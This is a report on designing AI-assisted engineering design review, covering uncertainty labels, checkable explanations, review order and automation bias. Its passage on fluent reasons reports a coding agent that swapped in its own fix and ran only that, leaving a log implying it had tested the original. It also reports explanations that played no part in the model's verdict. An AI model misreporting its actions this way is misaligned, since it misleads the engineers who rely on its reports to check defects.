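In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved participants' understanding of the AI and reduced their mental effort, but the larger amount did not make the system seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount. For a flag, this could reasonably mean showing one overall frequency and one sentence about the main doubt, with more detail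 available on request.

### Naming the source of the doubt

Researchers often divide uncertainty into randomness in the thing being predicted, which they call aleatoric, and gaps in the model's knowledge, which they call epistemic. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people treat the two differently. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

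(revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate),

using the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. Someone who moves from $300,000 to $350,000 after the AI suggests $400,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses. Half were told that the width of the range reflected randomness in house prices, and the other half were told that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Both groups relied on the AI less when the range was wider, but which explanation they received made no significant difference.

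In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 homes. One group saw only the range, and the other also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, not a significant difference. People who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often when uncertainty was high, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and only the result for randomness was clearly significant. Everyone had completed a tutorial and passed a test on the two kinds of uncertainty, so people without this training might make even less use of the distinction.

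In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance, but randomness in the data reduced it more than gaps in the model's knowledge did. The two studies together don't establish how people will respond to either label.

In both tasks, people could use the explanation only to decide how much to rely on the AI. An engineer can also respond to each source of doubt with a different check, which is the main reason to name the source on a flag. These experiments did not test that use.

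The division into randomness and missing knowledge is also a poor fit for design review. When number 61 is missing from a parts list, the answer isn't random and may be in the revision history. Chen and Cheng's labels are more useful because they separate a doubtful reading from a doubtful rule or missing evidence.

### Keeping severity apart from confidence

Confidence is how likely a flag is to be right, and severity is how much harm the defect would do if the flag is right. A single "risk" or "priority" score hides which of the two is high. Suppose one flag has a 90% chance of pointing to a wrong sheet number that would waste half an hour, and another has a 2.25% chance of pointing to a weak connection that would waste 20 hours. The expected loss is 0.45 hours for each, so a score based on it would be the same. But the engineer can correct the sheet number after a quick look, whereas the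 connection is probably sound and should be checked properly before the engineer alters it.

Merging severity and confidence into one label also misleads engineers about the assistant's reliability. If "critical" refers to severity, nine out of ten critical flags may be wrong even though each is worth checking. An engineer who takes "critical" to mean "almost certain" may reinforce a connection that is already strong enough, or may decide after several false alarms that the assistant is useless. The wording "Serious if right; about 1 in 10 flags like this were right" prepares the engineer for those false alarms.

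A firm also can't check a merged score against its log the way it can check a probability. The log records which flags were right, and that can't establish whether "priority 7" was the correct score. The software can still sort the list by probability times cost, as long as each flag shows the two separately.

In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues had 48 participants review code changes, some of them with a tool called Gherald. The study uses "risk" to mean only the likelihood of defects. For each change, Gherald shows facts such as the author's experience with the project and the number of earlier bugs in the same file. Participants with the tool judged more accurately how defect-prone the changes were and found more of the known defects. They also tended to find defects faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.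 The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

Yu and colleagues first considered a model that gives each change one overall risk score. In their trial on two software projects, fewer than half of the changes it flagged were defective, and its scores were hard to explain. They therefore showed the separate facts instead, but did not test these against a single score. Their results suggest that reviewers benefit from knowing where defects are likely, but the case for separating severity from confidence rests on the arithmetic above rather than on an experiment.

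### One flag, written badly and then well

Suppose one of the 30 flags in the 400-item example concerns a bolted connection. The model stated 90% confidence, which the firm's log corrects to 60%. A bad version of the flag would be:

> High risk (90%). I'm not sure, but the bolts in this connection very likely do not comply. Please review.

"High risk" might refer to severity or likelihood. The 90% is uncorrected, and "I'm not sure" contradicts both that figure and "very likely". The engineer also has to work out which bolts the flag refers to, what is wrong with them and how to check. A better version has six short parts.

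| Part | Text of the flag | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detail shows six bolts, but the connection schedule requires eight. | Inference |
| Location | Sheet S-12, detail 4; sheet S-30, row C7. | Inference |
| Frequency | About 6 in 10 flags like this were right (180 of 300 with the same original confidence). | Tested: miscalibrated percentages reduce the benefit of advice. Inference: this wording |
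| Severity | Serious if right: the connection may be too weak. | Inference |
| Source of doubt | Both numbers are legible, but it is unclear whether row C7 applies to this detail. | Tested only on price and cost estimates, with mixed results. Inference: its use in choosing a check |
| Next check | Find this connection on plan S-05 and see whether its mark is C7. | Inference |

The flag should also define "like this", as the text in brackets does. Once the firm has enough outcomes for conflicts between sheets, the flag should use the frequency for that type of defect instead. The reasons and evidence for the claim can go below these six parts.

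The engineer also needs to know about the 370 items without flags. As before, the assistant clears 300 of them and hands back the 70 connection details. The summary could read:

> The assistant judged 330 of 400 items. It flagged 30 and marked 300 "nothing found". The other 70, all connection details, still need to be checked by an engineer. The assistant could not decide on 45 of them and did not check 25 because sheets S-31 to S-33 did not load. It did not look for missing items on any sheet. In past audits, about 1 in 100 items marked "nothing found" was defective.

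The recommendation to include this summary is also an inference from the evidence on silence. Learning about omission errors did not help the students in Skitka's study avoid them, but this summary names three sheets and a type of defect, so engineers know where to look. The software should write the summary from its record of what it opened and checked, and place it above the flags so that engineers read it first.

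## Explaining a flag so that an engineer can check it

The flag on the bolted connection gives a claim and a next check, but little of the evidence behind them. An assistant can present that evidence so that an engineer can test the claim quickly, or it can give reasons that only make the flag more convincing. Experiments with AI explanations have found both effects.

### Explanations that raised acceptance

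In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of 20 LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned after each item whether they were right.

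Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was one or two sentences giving reasons for the AI's answer.

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged 82% of beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. On none of the tasks did an explanation significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone, even when a person had written it or chosen the highlights. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.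 The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and so learned to rely on it less.

They also had the software highlight evidence for both answers when the AI was less than about 89% confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so doubting it helped only people who could then work out the answer themselves.

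### Explanations that made checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

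Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No path minus highlighted path | Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No path minus highlighted path | Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
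| No path minus highlighted path | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path minus highlighted path | Medium, 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path minus highlighted path | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent minus bonus of 50 cents | Hard, 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The differences are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points, so they are better evidence of direction than of size. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but had no clear effect in easy or medium ones. A written path contained the same information, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze, and it did no better than giving no path. Paying people more for a right answer also reduced over-reliance.

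In another version, the path changed colour where it broke through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the result is based on roughly 45 decisions. The result also has limited use in design review, because software that can detect an illegal step in the assistant's reasoning should withhold the flag instead of colouring the step.

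### Does the cost of checking explain the disagreement?

A highlighted path through a maze nearly proves the AI's answer, because the exit is right if the path reaches it without crossing a wall, and tracing a line is much easier than searching a large maze. Highlighted words in a beer review prove much less, because the review may end with a complaint that outweighs the praise. Checking for one means reading the whole review, which was the original task and took about 17 seconds. The LSAT arguments were short, but testing one meant working through much of the question. Of the participants who described using the explanations, 17% on the reviews but only 2% on the LSAT said they used them to check the AI.

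Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret Bansal's results in much the same way. Their interpretation accounts for explanations that fail to help, but not for those that made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the mazes, people over-relied on the AI about as much with the laborious written directions as without them.

The missing factor is probably whether people can find the error in a wrong explanation. Every wrong path in Vasconcelos's mazes crossed a wall, whereas Bansal's team wrote an argument for every LSAT answer, right or wrong, in the same tone. Unlike Vasconcelos's experiment, Bansal's also showed the comparison group the AI's confidence and gave participants feedback throughout. The effort of checking could therefore plausibly explain part of the disagreement, but neither experiment separated it from how persuasive the explanation was.

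Design problems are often easier to check than to find. An engineer may need hours to find a conflict between two sheets, but only a minute to confirm it if the flag identifies both places. When the answer depends on professional judgment or a missing document, a well-written argument may persuade the engineer without making the answer any easier to check.

Doctors reading medical images also did better when an explanation pointed to a place in the image. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 images each, with AI advice and different kinds of explanation. Participants relied too much on the AI when the explanation was only in words. The most useful combination was words with a map of the image regions behind the AI's answer.

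### Explanations under uncertainty

Explanations may matter most when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne. Each participant did one session with basic explanations, which rated the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, and one with advanced explanations, which gave numerical likelihoods and a detailed justification. Both sessions had a balanced mix of faults with high and low diagnostic uncertainty.

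Performance fell significantly when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. The experiment changed the likelihood format and the justification together, so it can't show which helped. The justification may have mattered more, but this is a guess based on earlier comparisons of confidence formats, which found only small differences.

The same team had already compared giving explanations with giving none in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025). Thirty people used an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. Explanations improved their performance and raised their trust in the agent and their confidence in their own answers. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, though with only about ten people at each accuracy level,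 the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, a firm should not take engineers' trust in a well-explained flag as a sign that the assistant is accurate.

### How asking for an explanation changes the verdict

Requesting an explanation can also change what the model flags. In a November 2026 replication of an experiment by Jin and Chen, Farrag had the same six models review each program under several prompts, including one for a verdict alone and one for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would rely on the verdicts.

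With the corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. The 95% interval for the increase was 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Farrag made this comparison after seeing the results, but the planned comparison, which used the earlier labels, also showed a rise, from 10.6% to 16.0%. The models accepted about 1% of defective programs under either prompt, so asking for an explanation and a fix produced more false alarms and almost no extra detections.

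If the same rates applied to the 380 sound items in the 400-item example, wrong flags would rise from about 14 to 22, but engineers would get something they could test. According to other models used as judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect. The proposed fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of those reviews, or 85.1% on the strictest test sets.

The explanations also helped Farrag correct the labels. For 29 of the 39 mislabelled programs found in one systematic check, a model had already identified the defect. But when models rejected programs that were actually correct, 35 of their 121 suggested fixes failed the tests or did not run. An engineer should therefore confirm the defect before applying a suggested fix.

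A firm could ask the model for a verdict on every item, then for an explanation of only the flagged ones. This might avoid the extra false alarms, but Farrag did not test it, and a model that has already given a verdict may simply justify it.

### The parts of a checkable explanation

A useful explanation lets the engineer test each step that could be wrong. For most design flags, five parts are enough.

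| Part | What the flag shows | Error the engineer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Clause, edition and exact wording | The rule is out of date or does not apply |
| Region | An outline on the drawing, with enough around it to identify the object | The value belongs to something else |
| Values | Each number as read, with its unit, sheet and revision | A misread digit or an old drawing |
| Calculation | The formula with the numbers in it, the result and the limit | Wrong arithmetic or a wrong combination of limits |
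| Overturning fact | What would make the flag wrong, and where to look for it | Missing context |

The maze and medical experiments support marking the region. The other parts are inferences from how assistants fail. No experiment described here has tested all the parts together on engineers.

About three in ten of the people who described using Bansal's highlights said the highlights helped them skim the review. An engineer may likewise read only what is inside the outline, so the software should also mark any note elsewhere on the sheet that could overturn the flag.

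Similar defects from past projects are a poor substitute for these parts of the explanation. Example brackets had no detectable effect in the engineering experiment described earlier. In *Effects of AI and logic style explanations on users' decisions*, inductive explanations, which reason from particular cases to a general conclusion, were the most persuasive of three styles, even when the AI was wrong. A past defect may show that a problem is common, but the engineer still has to check whether this design has it.

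### A tolerance stack, worked through

Suppose two bearings and a spacer sit end to end in a housing, and an invented company standard requires a gap at the end. Each part may vary in length within its tolerance. The evidence below the flag could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Standard MS-14, 2025 edition, clause 6.3: "The end gap shall be at least 0.10 mm with all parts at their least favourable limits, unless an approved exception permits a statistical calculation." |
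| Region | The gap on sheet 1 and the four dimensions on sheets 2, 3 and 5, all outlined. |
| Values | Housing 60.00 ± 0.10 mm. Two bearings, each 15.00 ± 0.05 mm. Spacer 29.70 ± 0.10 mm (tolerance faint, possibly ± 0.01). |
| Calculation | Smallest gap = 59.90 − (15.05 + 15.05 + 29.80) = 0.00 mm. Required: 0.10 mm. |
| Overturning fact | An approved exception for this assembly. Sheets 1 to 5 mention none. The assistant had no access to the exceptions register. |

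With every part at its stated size, the gap is 60.00 − 59.70 = 0.30 mm, which looks ample. The problem appears only with the shortest housing and the longest bearings and spacer.

The faint tolerance doesn't affect the result. If it is ± 0.01, the longest spacer is 29.71 mm and the smallest gap is 0.09 mm, which is still too small. Software can check this by repeating the calculation with each plausible reading. It should then add "fails with either reading" to the flag, so that the engineer doesn't spend time on the faint digit.

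The exception does matter. A common statistical method assumes that the parts vary independently and are unlikely all to be at their worst limits together. It combines the tolerances as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.16 mm.

The smallest gap by this method is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 mm, which meets the requirement. The engineer should therefore look in the exceptions register first. If the register contains an exception for this assembly, the flag is wrong even though its readings and arithmetic are all correct.

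### Fluent reasons that did not produce the verdict

A model can write a convincing explanation that played no part in its verdict. In an extreme case, Bansal's LSAT task, people had written all the arguments and the model had chosen its answers without them. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse with these arguments than when they saw only its confidence.

A record of the assistant's actions can mislead in the same way. Farrag also tested a coding agent that could run programs, and it ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. An engineer who read "ran the program" in the log could wrongly conclude that the agent had reproduced the defect.

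For numerical checks, the firm can avoid much of this problem by having conventional software calculate the verdict from the values and limit shown in the flag. The engineer can then repeat the same calculation that produced the verdict. A model may still have chosen the wrong values or clause, but the engineer can see both.

Where a model gives the verdict directly, testers can check its explanation by running the model on a repaired version of the design. If the stated calculation produced the flag, shortening the spacer in the example to 29.50 mm should remove it, because the smallest gap becomes 0.20 mm. Changing an unrelated note should not affect the flag.

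### Wrong citations

A cited clause may not exist, may come from an old edition, or may be real and current but irrelevant. Software can catch the first two errors by looking up the clause in the edition the project uses. The software should also copy the clause's wording from that edition, because a model may misquote it. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the clause applies.

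If a correct flag cites the wrong clause, an engineer who looks it up and finds nothing about end gaps may reasonably dismiss the flag, leaving the defect in the design. *Fool Me Once?* similarly found that correct AI advice with a largely incorrect explanation harmed doctors' performance. Testers should therefore record separately whether the flag is right and whether each citation supports its claim. If the software can't find the clause, the flag should state the requirement, mark it as unconfirmed, and omit the clause number.

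### How long the explanation should be

The length of an explanation matters less than the work needed to test its claim. The written directions in the maze experiment were laborious because people had to match every step to the picture. An engineer has to do the same kind of work to check a paragraph that describes four dimensions on three sheets. Putting four small images beside the calculation removes most of that work. The model's full reasoning can stay behind a link for engineers who need it.

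If a better layout cut the time to check a flag from 15 minutes to 6, checking 30 flags would take 3 hours instead of 7.5. Engineers could use the 4.5 hours saved for nine half-hour inspections of items that the assistant handed back. Quicker checks would also justify raising less certain flags. For a minor fault that would waste half an hour, a flag would need a 20% chance of being right to be worth raising, instead of 50%. These times are illustrative. A firm should measure its own on a mix of right and wrong flags, because engineers can also save time by accepting a flag without checking it.

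## Arranging the review so that engineers keep looking for themselves

The wording of a flag can help an engineer judge that flag, but it doesn't help them find defects in unflagged items. In the 400-item example, an engineer who handles all 30 flags perfectly still leaves 8 defects in the design. A summary of what the assistant did not check shows where some of them might be, but an engineer still has to look for them. Whether they do depends largely on when they see the flags and how much time they have left for the unflagged items.

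A firm can arrange the review in four ways. In AI-first review, the engineer reads the assistant's flags and then reviews the design. In engineer-first review, the engineer reviews the design alone and then sees what the assistant can add. In independent review, the engineer and the assistant work separately, and somebody combines their lists. Or the firm can limit AI to clerical tasks, such as formatting and looking up cross-references, and leave the search for defects to people.

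### The competence shadow model

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) compares these orders using a mathematical model. The paper is about safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, but its reasoning also applies to finding design defects. The "competence shadow" is the set of problems that an engineer stops considering after reading an AI's analysis. Four mechanisms produce it, and the model includes a number for each that represents how much of the engineer's ability remains.

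| Mechanism | What happens | Share that survives (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's list suggests which kinds of problem matter, and the engineer thinks less about other kinds | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | The engineer spends time verifying the AI's findings instead of searching for others | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The engineer doubts and drops findings that the AI did not report | 0.7 |
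| Time compression | Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.10. Suppose an engineer alone would find 85% of the issues and the AI finds 65%. In AI-first review, the share found is then

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68.

Of 100 issues, the AI finds 65 and the engineer adds 3, for a total of 68. The engineer would have found 85 alone.

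None of the four numbers comes from a measurement. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying the AI's output, and the calculation uses 70%, but nobody has measured this in safety engineering. The model also assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the issues, which is probably too pessimistic because people tend to find the obvious problems early in a search.

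The table gives the formula for each order, where *h* is the share of issues the engineer would find alone and *a* is the share the AI finds. Siddique calls the results performance bounds, although they are expected values.

| Order of work | Share of issues found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.10 × *h* | 68% |
| Engineer first | *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7 × 0.7 × *a* | 90% |
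| Both independently, with three engineers | 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − *h*)³ × (1 − *a*) | 88% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | *h* × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |

In the engineer-first formula, one 0.7 is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts. The other 0.7 accounts for the AI following the framing of the engineer's list after reading it. The 0.12 in the independent formula represents issues that everyone misses. The clerical formula assumes a 3% chance that someone treats a task as clerical when it needs judgment, and that this mistake affects half of the issues. If that chance rises to 15%, the result falls to 79%.

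These results are not directly comparable, because the AI-first engineer has only 60% of the usual time, the engineer-first one has all of it, and independent review has three engineers instead of one. Applying Siddique's formulas to one engineer, with the same time in every order, gives different results.

| Order of work, one engineer | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70% | 68% |
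| Engineer first | 90% | 67% |
| Both independently | 84% | 76% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | 84% | 50% |
| No AI | 85% | 51% |

When reviewers have the full time, engineer-first review finds 20 points more than AI-first review. This advantage disappears when managers cut the time by 40%, so a firm that adopts the engineer-first order but also shortens the schedule may gain nothing.

The 84% for independent review can't be right, because the combined list includes everything the engineer found, which is already 85%. The formula assumes that 12% of issues are invisible to everyone, but the engineer's 85% doesn't account for them. If the engineer's and the AI's misses were unrelated, the combined list would contain 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 95% of issues, so the true figure is probably between 85% and 95%.

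The model also gives the minimum the AI must find for AI-first review to do no harm. For an engineer who finds 85%, the AI must find at least 84% when time is short. (The paper gives 74%, but its formula yields 84%.) If the engineer would find only 50% and the AI finds 60%, the order hardly matters, since AI-first review finds 63% with full time and engineer-first review finds 65%.

It matters far more for the kinds of defect the assistant can't find. Suppose the assistant catches no missing items, as in the earlier test results, and an engineer alone would catch half of them. Under the model, an engineer doing AI-first review with full time would catch 0.168 × 0.50, or about 8%. The real drop may be smaller. In the code review experiment that showed how flags narrow the search, developers seem to have kept roughly 28% of their ability to find what GPT-4 had missed. The model's figures are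 17% with full time and 10% without it. Even at 28%, engineers would catch only 14% of the missing items.

### Does committing to an answer first help?

Anchoring is the pull that an early number or suggestion has on a later judgment. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor figure either before or after background information, then made estimates. On average, those who saw the figure first moved 51% of the way from it towards the true value, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68%. This was a general estimation task without AI flags, but it supports letting engineers study the design before they see any flags.

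*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with having a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. The separate decisions were more accurate. They also did better in a comparison based on more than 50,000 choices by people whose AI advice came with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin toss. People who received advice could not tell right advice from wrong well enough, and they followed advice too rarely. The method needs a second person for every disagreement, and it applies to questions with fixed answers. In design review, it could settle whether a reported defect is real, but it would not find defects that nobody had reported.

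People who answer first can still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw it again with one of six kinds of support.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Total | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
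|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 203 | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 283 | 19 | 264 |
| Right | Right | 1,193 | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 481 | 200 | 281 |

Everyone in the experiment answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. Seeing it raised their accuracy from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 46% of their right answers, and when it was right, they corrected only 42% of their wrong ones. Because no one saw the AI's answer at the start, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse that way.

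In one of the six kinds of support, the AI wrote questions to prompt people to reflect on its suggestion. These questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but showing people both the AI's confidence and their own did. Each kind of support had only 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported a larger comparison of prompts, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written documents. Each document came with the AI's plan for writing it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

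People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed documents significantly less often than people prompted to consider a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively, but their accuracy results conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the documents most accurately. In a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the participant, its odds of an accurate judgment were less than half those of the group without a prompt. The experiment is therefore weak support for adding such prompts to a review.

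Other results are also mixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to think about a suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer.

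An engineer-first pass is therefore useful even if wrong flags can still mislead engineers. Its main benefit is that an engineer searches the unflagged items and writes down the findings before the flags can redirect the search.

### What reviewers prefer, and what forcing costs

Reviewers may prefer the opposite order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees, most of them software engineers, each reviewed two real code changes. An assistant provided a summary and possible problems at the start of one review, but only answered questions in the other because the researchers did not want to steer reviewers towards particular lines.

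Participants generally preferred the AI-led version, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code or wanted full control. The researchers observed and interviewed participants but did not count the defects they found, so the results don't show which version worked better. One developer who saw the AI's suggestions first worried that concentrating on them meant missing something else. The same developer proposed getting a summary of the change from the assistant, looking for problems alone, and then asking the assistant for any others.

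That proposal suits design review well because the engineer gets help with an unfamiliar package without seeing any flags. The summary should describe what the design contains and what changed, without marking which parts look risky. It could still leave out something important, so the engineer should work from the drawings and use the summary only to get oriented.

Forcing is also unpopular in other fields. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca's participants often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. In Ghosh and colleagues' own interviews with 12 people, some called the prompts annoying or said they interrupted their thinking, but most preferred having a prompt to having none. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the AI's findings available either at the start or after a provisional decision. Those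 who had to decide first rated the AI's advice less useful. A firm should expect complaints about an engineer-first rule, and engineers may enter a token answer just to unlock the flags.

The larger drawback is the time required. At half an hour per item, an unaided review of all 400 items would take 200 hours, compared with 7.5 hours to check 30 flags. Few projects have that much time, so engineers have to concentrate the unaided pass on the items where a missed defect would do the most harm.

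### A workable order for one package

Suppose connections are the high-consequence items in the example. The assistant raises 6 of its 30 flags on connections and hands back another 70 connections, leaving 76 to review. The steps below combine the independent and engineer-first orders. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. The lead engineer lists the high-consequence items before anyone runs the assistant, so that the flags can't influence the choice.
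2. An engineer reviews all 76 connections without seeing any flags, and records each one as sound, defective or undecided, with a note of what they checked. The assistant reviews the same drawings without access to these notes.
3. The software saves the engineer's record and then releases the flags.
4. The engineer compares the two sets of findings, and a second engineer settles any disagreements.
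5. The engineer makes a last search for the kinds of defect that the assistant tends to miss.

If the assistant can't see the engineer's notes, it can't follow the engineer's framing. In Siddique's model, withholding the notes raises the engineer-first result from 90% to 92%.

In the comparison, a finding that only the engineer made should stay on the list until someone records a technical reason for removing it. The fact that the assistant did not flag it is not such a reason. Siddique assumes that engineers drop 30% of these findings, and Chen's participants gave up right answers even more often when the AI contradicted them. For findings that only the assistant made, the engineer checks the evidence as for any other flag. The second engineer should see each disputed finding without being told whether it came from the colleague or the assistant, to avoid favouring either. The audit samples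 should include items that neither the first engineer nor the assistant reported.

The unaided pass needs its own time budget. In this example, it takes 38 hours, the flags take 7.5, and ten disagreements at half an hour each take 5, or 50.5 hours in total. If a manager cuts the total by 40%, 30.3 hours remain. The flags and disagreements are visible tasks that someone has to close, so the team will probably do those first. That leaves 17.8 hours for the unaided pass, less than half of what it needs and enough for only 35 of the 76 connections. Engineers who rush are also easier to sway. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight under a countdown.

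Siddique warns that this pressure can build from project to project. Managers see fast results and no loss of quality, so they shorten the schedule again. To resist this, a firm can set the hours for the unaided pass before the assistant runs, based on the number and type of items. It can also require the same approval for cutting those hours as for dropping a design check.

The unaided pass adds no work for 70 of the 76 connections, because the assistant would have handed them back for an engineer to inspect anyway. It does add three hours for the six flagged connections, the time spent on disagreements, and the wait before the flags appear.

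### Prompts that name what may be missing

A general reminder is unlikely to help with the last search, since showing the word "Verify" on the screen did not reduce either kind of error among the students in Skitka's study. A prompt should name a defect type and a place, such as "In tests, the assistant found none of 4 missing items. Check sheets S-12 to S-20 for connections with no bolt size." The firm can write these prompts using its measurements of the assistant's recall for each defect type.

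*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that builds such a list automatically. For every action a controller can take, the tool creates four slots, one for each general way the action could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. In design review, software could pair every connection with each relevant defect type and require the engineer or the assistant to complete an entry for each pair. This would expose gaps in the search, but a completed form would not prove that anyone looked carefully.

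A list like this can also narrow the search to the items on it. Engineers should therefore search freely before they see the prompts, and the form should have room for defects that fit none of the categories.

### Training engineers to work with the assistant

Warning engineers about automation bias is not enough. Learning about it helped the students in Skitka's study resist the aid's wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. In the city-photo experiment, a warning hardly improved accuracy. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's review as showing that training alone does not prevent automation bias in either experts or beginners.

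Training may help more if it shows engineers where their own assistant fails. A firm can run the assistant on past packages with known defects, then have engineers review them with its flags. The packages should include both wrong flags and defects the assistant missed. At 60% recall, the assistant misses 8 defects in a package of 20, which gives engineers examples they seldom get in daily work. This benefit is inferred, because none of these experiments tested such practice on engineers.

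Feedback should come after each sheet, while engineers still remember what they looked at. It should list the incorrect flags they accepted, the correct ones they rejected, and the unflagged defects they missed. A single score would not be enough, because the students working on trusses misjudged the AI even with feedback on every choice.

Engineers also need to be able to review a design without the assistant, or the unaided pass will find little. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests withholding AI tools that do graduates' traditional work from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. A firm could also have experienced staff review some packages without AI, so that they keep practising the whole search.

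### What professional bodies ask of the engineer who signs

Professional guidance leaves responsibility with the engineer, whatever the assistant reports. The Institution of Structural Engineers, based in Britain, gives the most specific rules in *Calculation models*. Designers may use a language model to look for omissions or inconsistencies in their own reasoning. Once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for it. The Institution says engineers can't currently rely on language models as independent checkers. Its warnings about their arithmetic draw on a ChatGPT answer from June 2025, and models have improved since, but the rule about responsibility doesn't depend on how good the models are.

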